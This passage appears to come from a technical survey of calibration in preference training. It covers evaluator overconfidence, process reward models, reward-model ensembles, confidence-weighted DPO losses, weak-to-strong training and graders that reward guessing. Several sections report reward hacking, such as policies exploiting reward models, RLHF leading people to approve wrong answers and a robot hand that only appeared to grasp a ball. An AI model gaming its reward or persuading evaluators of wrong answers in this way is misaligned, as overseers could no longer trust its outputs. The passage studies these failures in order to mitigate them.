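The starting policy scored 72.2%. Both evaluators underestimated the policy on average, and the gap did not grow over 100 training steps. So moderate training does not always make an evaluator overconfident. Training with the better-calibrated evaluator produced a policy that was 1.3 points more accurate, but with one run each, that difference could easily be chance.

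The same evaluator was overconfident in a run on 1,758 hard problems, each of which the starting policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. It gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, although only 17% were. Its AUROC was still 0.89, and the share of wrong answers it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout, so the policy was not learning to exploit it.

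The difficulty of the problems probably explains the error. The researchers fitted the correction to answers that were right 36% of the time. If the evaluator's evidence is just as strong on harder problems, we can adjust its odds for the lower success rate of 17% by multiplying them by (0.17/0.83) / (0.36/0.64), or about 0.36. A probability of 50% would then become 27%. The same reasoning would explain why the evaluator was too cautious on the full set of problems, most of which the policy could solve at least half the time. Developers may therefore need to recalibrate the evaluator whenever they change the training problems, even if the policy has hardly changed.

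The researchers work for the company that built the evaluator. They tested the trained policies' accuracy but not their calibration, so the experiment does not show whether a calibrated reward makes a policy's confidence more reliable.

### Scoring unfinished solutions

Some reward models score each step of a solution. The score for an unfinished solution estimates the chance that the policy will go on to reach the right answer, and this chance depends on the policy as well as the text. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, therefore split the error into two parts:

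score − q_new = (score − q_old) + (q_old − q_new)

Here q_old is the chance of success for the policy that generated the reward model's training data, and q_new is the same chance for the policy it now scores. Suppose the old policy would finish a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and a weaker new one 50% of the time. A score of 85% is then 35 points too high for the new policy, but only 5 of those points come from the reward model's error about the old policy. The other 30 come from the change in policy, so more data from the old policy could not remove them.

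Qiao and colleagues found that a reward model's scores were too high on average when they tested it with a weak policy, especially on unfamiliar problems. Training can also cause the opposite error, because labels from an earlier version of the policy become too low if the policy gets better at finishing solutions.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in Qwen2.5 Math PRM 7B, a reward model that scores each step of a solution. They had each policy finish its partial solutions many times and compared the policy's success rate with the reward model's score. They then replaced the reward model's last layer with one that outputs a range, and trained it on each policy's results for 500 other mathematics questions. The table gives ECE before and after this change, with the middle of the range used as the score after it.

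| Policy | MATH-500: before | After | AIME: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The original scores were usually too high, and for three of these four policies the error was larger on the harder AIME problems. The result for Llama 3.2 1B on AIME is near-perfect, but that policy solves only 0.4% of the problems, so giving every partial solution a score of zero would do about as well.

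To produce a range, the new layer estimates several quantiles, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. For the 10% quantile, the training loss adds 0.9 for each unit by which the estimate is too high and 0.1 for each unit it is too low. The loss is lowest when the true success rate falls below the estimate 10% of the time, so the estimate is a cautious lower limit. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) criticises this method for fitting each quantile separately, and instead learns one function for all of them.

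A lower limit helps decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success requires about log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, or 7 when p is 50% and 44 when it is 10%. With the original scores as p, Llama 3.2 1B generated about one solution per MATH-500 problem and reached 23% accuracy. With the lower limits as p, it generated about 41 and reached 46%, close to the 48% it got with all 64.

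A developer could also use the lower limit as a training reward, so that the policy gets a low reward for responses whose reward is uncertain. Neither paper on ranges tested this. The reward model also learns its ranges from data, so they may be too narrow for responses unlike any in that data.

### Ensembles and penalties on disagreement

Another way to detect uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted five reward models to the same data with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. Suppose one reward model greatly overrates response A, and λ is 0.5:

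| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.5 from all five | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The average favours A, while the two cautious rules favour B. The researchers tested these rules with a large reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done, and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n selection, the cautious rules prevented the fall in quality and gave final quality up to about 75% higher than a single reward model did. In reinforcement learning, they reduced the fall but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent it, which noticeably lowered quality.

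Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size, using five random seeds for pretraining and five for fine-tuning. On familiar data, the models' accuracy was nearly identical. But on two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs worked best. On a summarisation task, the summaries they selected beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85% for single models.

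The members of even the best ensembles shared errors. The policy also shifted to lists, as described above, when it was trained against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length under one ensemble, while another, which scored factual accuracy, led the policy to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. When all five reward models overrate the same feature, they disagree little, so the penalty almost disappears. The researchers suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well on close calls but not on responses far from the training data, where all the members may extend the same pattern too far.

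Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose each of J evaluators makes an error c that they all share, plus an independent error u of its own. Then

variance of the average score's error = var(c) + var(u)/J

expected disagreement = var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The shared error appears only in the first formula. If five evaluators all give a response 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all five scores are 3 points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so we need outside information to distinguish the two.

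*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that using several models as evaluators made the reward smoother. Late in training, however, the reward kept rising while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell, as it had with a single evaluator. Ensembles also use more memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from one reward model.

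### Fresh labels and reweighted old ones

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that if developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, final quality rises by β · d · log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. They did not test the estimate's assumption that α and β stay the same in every round.

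Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the need for new labels by retraining the reward model on the old pairs, with more weight on pairs that the policy has become more likely to write. If the policy has become twice as likely to write one response and three times as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is 6. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to compare summaries from Pythia 1B with reference summaries. Pythia won 73.6% of comparisons when trained with their method and 62.9% when trained with ordinary PPO. It won only 57.1%, with large differences between runs, when the reward model was retrained on fresh responses with synthetic labels, so fresh responses may not help if their labels are poor.

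The reweighting probably accounts for only part of the gain. Because the raw weights varied too much to use, the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.01. Their method also replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy. In a separate test with one run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

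Coste et al., Eisenstein et al. and Ackermann et al. measured the quality of the trained policy's responses but not the policy's calibration. Their remedies could preserve quality and still leave the policy overconfident, because training can concentrate the policy's probability on one answer even when the evaluator is accurate.

### Checking the evaluator on each new policy

Developers can also test whether an evaluator's calibration still holds. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, start with a small sample of responses that have both a cheap score from an AI judge and a trusted label. They fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected trusted labels and never decreases as the judge's score rises. For each new policy, they then collect a few more trusted labels and calculate the average of

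trusted label − predicted label

If this average is clearly different from zero, the old calibration does not hold for the new policy. Developers then have to recalibrate the judge or stop using it to estimate how good that policy is.

The researchers tested the method on 4,961 prompts and five policies, using GPT-5 instead of people to provide the trusted labels. The calibration held for three new policies but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, overrating its responses by an average of 0.31. With trusted labels for 5% of the data, the method ranked pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time.

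They also calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from the uncorrected judge scores, but these contained the true value in none of the 50 runs. Such intervals account for chance variation between responses but not for the judge's bias. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval for 5,000 responses extends only about 0.007 on either side of the average, so a bias of 0.05 puts the true value far outside it. More responses would narrow the interval without reducing the bias. Intervals that accounted for the bias and for uncertainty in the calibration contained the true value about 95% of the time.

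The test can miss the fault that matters most for overconfidence, because it checks only the judge's average error. A judge that overrates plain wrong answers and underrates hedged right ones by the same total amount would pass. Testing plain and hedged responses separately would expose this error, but would need a larger set of trusted labels.

### When people are the evaluator

Trusted labels help only if they are right, and people can make systematic errors. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels and what people want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Wen and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in language models, where RLHF made people more likely to approve wrong answers.

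Fresh labels help less when people approve persuasive wrong answers, because retraining on those labels teaches the reward model to reward similar answers. A calibration test against the same people's labels would not detect the error. Finding it requires a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the answer looks, such as running a program or comparing the answer with a known solution.

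## Losses that weight training examples by confidence

Trusted labels are scarce, so most training pairs come with only the evaluator's verdict. Developers can still weight each pair by the evaluator's confidence, so that a verdict given with 95% confidence changes the policy more than one given with 55%. Several losses do this, and the evaluator's overconfidence affects them differently.

### Soft labels

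The simplest method puts the evaluator's probability p into the DPO loss in place of a hard label:

loss = −p · log σ(βh) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βh)

As before, h is how much training has raised the log-odds of response A over response B. The loss is lowest when βh equals ln(p/(1 − p)), the same target as for a reward model.

Suppose a judge reports 95% confidence on a large group of pairs but is right on only 80% of them. Soft labels then train the model toward a reward difference of 2.94, when the judge's accuracy justifies only 1.39. If β is 1 and the two responses start out equally likely, the trained policy chooses the judge's preferred response 95% of the time instead of 80%. Dividing the judge's log-odds by 2.1 before training would remove the error. Even uncorrected, the soft label does less harm than a single hard label, which sets no limit on the reward difference.

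Xie and colleagues point out that DPO fits the probability that one response is preferred, not the probability of the response itself, so even a correct soft label does not make the policy calibrated about facts.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) is a rare study that measured the student's calibration. It describes training BERT, a small text classifier, on soft labels made from a language model's stated confidence. This lowered ECE, probably because training averages out some of the noise in the teacher's confidence. But a classifier directly estimates the label, so the result may not hold for a policy that writes text.

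### Label smoothing

Most preference datasets contain only hard labels. Conservative DPO softens them all by the same amount, on the assumption that a share ε of them are wrong. If L(A, B) is the ordinary DPO loss with A as the chosen response, the conservative loss is

loss = (1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) + ε · L(rejected, chosen)

This is the soft-label loss with p = 1 − ε for every pair. With ε = 0.1, the target difference is 2.20 instead of infinity. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's language model training library lists ε as a setting between 0 and 0.5. The default is 0, so developers get hard labels unless they change it.

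Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that smoothing biases the policy when some labels really have been reversed at random. The reversed labels already pull the observed preference toward 50%, and smoothing pulls it further. Their robust DPO subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen) ] / (1 − 2ε)

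Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the ordinary loss on the original labels. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and 10% of labels come out reversed. With many labels, A then wins 74% of them, and the three losses lead to different targets:

| Loss | Preference it fits | Target difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 69% | 0.81 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 80% | 1.39 |

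With one label per pair, however, the robust loss makes overconfidence worse. It has no lowest value and keeps falling as the lead grows, so only opposing labels on similar pairs can limit the lead. The names also cause confusion, because *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) uses the name "robust DPO" for the conservative formula.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed. A sentiment model scored the reviews, and training on clean labels gave a score of 0.99. They also used the three losses to train reward models, then trained policies against those models with PPO.

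| Method | Ordinary loss | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, so strong preferences were justified, which favours the robust loss. In a dialogue test with Llama 2 7B, ordinary DPO raised the win rate by 46% over the starting policy's, conservative DPO by 39% and robust DPO by 51%. These tests measured the quality of the responses, not the policy's calibration. Robust DPO also needs more data, by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

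Label smoothing removes the infinite target, but it gives every pair the same finite one. With ε = 0.2, that target is 1.39, which is far too high for a pair on which people split 55% to 45%, where 0.20 is justified, and too low for one on which 99% agree. Smoothing also doesn't correct a systematic error. If a judge usually prefers the unhedged version of a wrong answer, any ε below 0.5 weakens that preference without reversing it.

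### Weights and margins

A different approach keeps the hard label and multiplies the pair's loss by a weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use

weight = 2 · (p − 0.5)

where p is the evaluator's probability for the response it prefers. A verdict of 50% has no weight, and one of 100% has full weight. The judge that gives 95% but is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 0.9 where 0.6 is justified, so its pairs count 1.5 times as much as they should.

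*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) puts the same factor inside the DPO loss by replacing each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. The loss simplifies to −log σ((2p − 1) · βh). The paper reports that the soft-label loss performed poorly when most labels had only modest confidence. According to Google DeepMind slides on this method, the soft-label loss models preferences well but does not always improve the text the policy generates.

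Developers can also require a larger margin between the preferred and rejected responses on pairs where the evaluator is more confident. The loss then becomes −log σ(βh − m), where m is the required margin.

The next table shows how hard each loss pushes the policy toward the chosen response as the lead βh grows, when the evaluator's confidence is 95%. The push is the rate at which the loss falls per unit of lead. The table uses ε = 5% for robust DPO and a margin of 2.94.

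| Loss | Lead of 0 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Soft label | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Weighted | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Geometric | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Robust | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Margin | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The soft-label, weighted and geometric losses start with the same gradient, but only the soft-label loss stops increasing the policy's preference for the chosen response at a finite margin, and it pulls the policy back if the margin grows further. A lower weight on a doubtful pair makes the policy learn from it more slowly and lets more certain pairs outweigh it when they conflict. The weight does not limit how strongly the policy ends up preferring the chosen response if nothing opposes that preference.

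### When weighting reduces noise

Suppose a judge labels 100 similar pairs, giving 95% on half of them and 60% on the other half. The weights are 0.9 and 0.2, so each confident label counts 4.5 times as much as an unsure one. The effect depends on how often the judge is right in each half:

| Right when it gives 95% | Right when it gives 60% | Wrong labels | Wrong labels' share of the total weight |
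|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 22.5% | 11.4% |
| 80% | 60% | 30.0% | 23.6% |
| 77.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 60% | 95% | 22.5% | 33.6% |

Weighting halves the noise from the calibrated judge in the first row. It also reduces the noise from the overconfident judge in the second row, because that judge is still right more often when it is more confident. However, that judge's ten confident errors are a third of its errors but receive 69% of the weight on wrong labels. Weighting doesn't change the noise in the third row, where confidence carries no information, and increases it in the last row.

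The benefit of weighting therefore depends more on whether confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, than on calibration. But extreme overconfidence can remove that benefit. If a judge reports nearly 100% confidence on every pair, as judges often do after writing out their reasoning, all the weights are close to 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

Afzali and colleagues tested their weights with small annotators, OPT 125M and Qwen2.5 0.5B. They trained each annotator on 30% of a human preference dataset, had it label the rest, and trained larger policies on those labels. A separate reward model then compared each policy's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained policy won, averaged over three datasets.

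| Policy and loss | Human labels | Annotator's labels, unweighted | Annotator's labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B, DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| OPT 13B, IPO | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| OPT 13B, robust DPO | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, robust DPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

Weighting raised the win rate by an average of 3.4 points over the same labels without weights. The gain over ordinary DPO shrank as the policy got larger. On one dataset, weighting raised the win rate by 7.5 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3.2 for the 7B model, but lowered it by 0.8 for the 14B model. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

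In a test with Qwen models, using p itself as the weight lowered the average win rate from 72.7% to 69.4%. This weight counts a verdict with p = 0.5 half as much as a certain one, so the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from giving almost no weight to verdicts near 0.5.

The paper calls its weight well calibrated, but supports this only by noting that the weight lies between 0 and 1. The annotators agreed with the human labels on 63% to 69% of pairs. Since they had been trained on hard labels for five passes, their probabilities could easily have been too extreme. The researchers judged the policies by win rate, which does not show whether the extra weight on confident labels made them overconfident.

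### Dropping uncertain pairs

Filtering is a form of weighting in which each pair gets a weight of either zero or one. Afzali and colleagues also trained policies on only the 30% of pairs the annotator was most confident about. This often worked better than training on all of the annotator's labels, but weighting worked better still, with an average win rate of 72.3% compared with 68.5% for filtering. The best cut-off for filtering varied between datasets.

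Filtering seems to help more when the labels are less accurate. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models at OpenAI on labels from much smaller ones. Keeping only the most confident 5% to 20% of labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. The small models' labels were typically well calibrated, so poor calibration does not explain why filtering stopped helping. More accurate labels leave fewer errors to remove, while filtering still discards most of the data. The accuracy of Afzali's annotators was in or near the range where filtering helped.

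A rule that keeps the most confident 30% of examples depends only on their ranking, so rescaling the confidences without reordering them doesn't change which examples are kept. Calibration matters a great deal with a fixed cut-off. If seven out of ten judges agree, the raw confidence is only 70%, so a cut-off of 0.9 rejects the item even if such majorities are nearly always right. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that this cut-off kept only 15% of JudgeBench items when confidence came from a jury's raw votes, and 99.9% after calibration. The size of that effect is doubtful, because the items kept after calibration were all correct, whereas Tian and colleagues got an accuracy of about 80% from a majority vote on the same benchmark.

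Developers can also use the policy's implicit rewards to identify bad labels. *ROPO* (2024) points out that ordinary DPO gives more weight to labels that the policy disagrees with. If the policy's implicit reward favors the rejected response by two points, the pair's gradient gets a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.12 if it favors the chosen response by two points. This corrects the policy if the label is right but amplifies the error if the label is wrong. ROPO weights pairs more cautiously and filters out suspicious ones, but this also weakens or removes the correction when the label is right and the policy is wrong.

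Filtering can also counter deliberate tampering, which breaks label smoothing's assumption that errors are random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) finds that trimming pairs works well against an attacker who flips whichever labels have the most impact. Its guarantees apply only to a simplified class of policies. They concern how far the trained policy departs from one trained on clean labels, and don't establish whether either policy is calibrated.

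### Confidence weights in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an evaluator's probability can act as both the reward and the weight. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3 1.7B with a calibrated evaluator, using a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by its standard deviation. Two answers with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore get advantages of ±0.4, while two with rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 get only ±0.05. Ordinary GRPO would give both pairs the same advantages.

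Better calibration had little room to improve this policy. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was no right answer to favour over a wrong one. When exactly one answer was right, the calibrated evaluator ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the less calibrated judge. On hard problems, the calibrated evaluator was overconfident overall but still gave right answers too little credit. Right answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap about a third as large as the answer key's. Rewards that are too high on average can therefore still push the policy too weakly toward right answers.

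Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, weight updates for a model that writes its own questions, answers them and judges the answers. The weight for an answer is

weight = v · c_V · c_J, limited to between 0.1 and 1

Here v is the model's rating of the question, c_V is its confidence in that rating, and c_J is its confidence in its judgment of the answer. It computes confidence from the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the judgment:

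confidence = 1 − entropy / log(vocabulary size)

The researchers do not calibrate this number, and its scale makes it nearly useless as a weight. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a model that splits its probability evenly between two options at every token has a confidence of 94%. Even high uncertainty would barely reduce the update, so most of the variation in the weights probably comes from v.

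The reported gains are also hard to believe. Qwen3 0.6B's accuracy on MMLU rises from 44% to 95%, while Qwen2.5 3B's rises only from 63% to 68%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters is unlikely to gain that much general knowledge from questions it wrote itself. The paper measures accuracy but doesn't show whether the policies became better or worse calibrated.

*ConfClip* (2025) multiplies the reward for correctness by the policy's own confidence, measured as the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If a wrong answer gets 0, higher confidence raises the policy's expected reward, however unlikely it is to be right. If a wrong answer gets −1, more confident errors get larger penalties, but maximum confidence still gives the highest expected reward whenever the policy is right more than half the time. In both cases, a policy that is right 70% of the time can expect more reward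 for maximum confidence than for 70% confidence.

### Letting a strong student disagree

Burns and colleagues' main method uses the confidence of the model being trained, rather than that of the evaluator. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves, and studied this with a small model supervising a large one. A student that copies the small model's labels perfectly also copies its errors. Their auxiliary confidence loss lets the student keep some of its own answers:

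loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability of "yes", f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for fitting one set of probabilities to another. The two terms combine into a single target:

target = (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student's rounded answer is "yes". With α = 0.5, the target for "yes" is 65%, so the student keeps its answer. Even a supervisor that gives "no" a probability of 100% can only lower the target to 50%. The researchers used a final α of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student first learned the task from the supervisor.

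They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Across 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students trained with this loss agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer errors. When student and supervisor were close in size, the loss helped little or reduced accuracy.

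The same loss can also make the student more confident in its mistakes. If the student's rounded answer is a wrong "yes" and the supervisor gives "yes" 30%, α = 0.75 sets a target of 82.5%, even if the student had started at 55%. The loss can also make a student overconfident when both models agree. If the supervisor gives "yes" 60% and the student rounds to "yes", the target is 90%, which is justified only if the student is right far more often than the supervisor's 60% implies. The supervisor's label limits the damage by keeping the target below 100% unless the supervisor also gives the student's answer 100%, a limit that is absent when a policy is trained on its own majority vote.

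Rounding could also make the student give the same answer to every question. To prevent this, the researchers set the rounding cut-off so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. They note that this is practical only for questions with a few possible answers, so the method does not transfer directly to a policy that writes free text.

Later tests found smaller benefits. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), the confidence loss slightly improved GPT-2 models on data about harmless responses. The researchers kept α at 0.2 because their batches were small and the extra term made training unstable. They consistently got better results from reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction. For a yes-or-no question, this loss is

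−f · ln( f_w / (1 − f_w) ) + a constant

Reverse cross-entropy also weights labels by confidence. A label of 50% has no effect, while one of 80% pushes the student with a strength of 1.39 and one of 95% with a strength of 2.94. But used alone, this loss is lowest when the student is completely certain, whether the label is 60% or 95%, so higher accuracy may come with more overconfidence.

Other variants set the balance separately for each example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) combines ordinary and reverse cross-entropy based on how far the supervisor's label is from 50%. *Vision Superalignment* (2024), which applies the idea to image models, adjusts α based on the model's confidence. If that confidence comes from a student that is most confident when it is wrong, the adjustment preserves the answers that most need correcting.

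A student that copies fewer of its supervisor's errors may also learn less of what the supervisor is meant to teach. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes an experiment in which a weaker model taught GPT-4o mini a new style of answering. The researchers could not change the loss, so they imitated the change by training on two answers to each question, one from the weaker model and one from GPT-4o mini itself. Accuracy improved, but the student picked up less of the style. If the weaker model were teaching the student to hedge more, the same method could preserve the student's overconfident wording along with its knowledge.

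## Right-or-wrong graders and rewards that score stated confidence

Weighting by confidence is a way to handle an evaluator's mistakes, but even an evaluator that makes none can train a model to be overconfident if it gives no credit for expressing doubt. When the reward depends only on correctness, a guess that is unlikely to be right still earns more on average than "I don't know".

### Why guessing wins

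Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, under a right-or-wrong grader, a policy's best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the policy believes about the answer key. At least one answer must have some chance of being right, while abstaining always scores zero. They first made the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

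The argument begins with base models, which have to predict facts they cannot work out from any pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but a right-or-wrong grader gives it no incentive to do so. Two OpenAI models show this effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column shows their scores when each error loses a point.

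| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score with the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini makes nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy does not seem to reflect less knowledge. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

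Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI judges with a ten-point scale, on which an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors scores 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so the incentive to guess affects the trained model even if no benchmark serves directly as a reward. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from it.

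### A stated penalty for errors

Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and put the size of the deduction in the question. If the policy should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so the policy should give it. One that is 60% likely to be right earns −0.6, so the policy should decline. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, and one of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

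Stating the penalty matters because different uses call for different levels of caution. A policy that is given the penalty can guess freely in a quiz and answer more cautiously when errors are harmful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this behavioural calibration, and researchers can test it by changing the threshold and checking whether the policy's errors and refusals change to match.

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea by having four leading models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if their two answers disagreed. This check reduced errors, but it also discarded some right answers. The table shows average scores with and without the check.

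| Model | Ordinary accuracy: no check | With check | Stated 1-point penalty: no check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models based on accuracy alone, but adopt it based on the stated penalty. The models were also overconfident. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, every model scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, so it would have done better by never answering.

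In ordinary conversation, users rarely state a threshold. A policy that attaches a reliable confidence to each answer would let them choose one afterwards.

### Adding a Brier penalty to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a policy to do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The policy writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

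reward = z − (q − z)²

The first term is the usual point for being right, and the second is the Brier penalty. A wrong answer costs 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q equals p, so the policy gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. That reward is p², so the policy still gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. Suppose "Lyon" has a 40% chance of being right. "Lyon, 40%" earns 0.16 on average and "Lyon, 95%" earns −0.14, whereas a correctness-only reward gives both 0.40. Switching to an answer that is 60% likely to be right, and stating 60%, raises the average reward to 0.36.

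RLCR does not train the policy to abstain, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.01 on average, slightly more than "I don't know". But RLCR does reward the policy for stating 10% confidence in that guess.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model using GRPO without a KL penalty. One set of runs used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, the researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Another set used 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each policy on similar questions and on five or six datasets of other kinds. The classifier in the table is a second 7B model, trained to predict whether the ordinary policy's answers were right.

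| Training questions | Version | Familiar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | New: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
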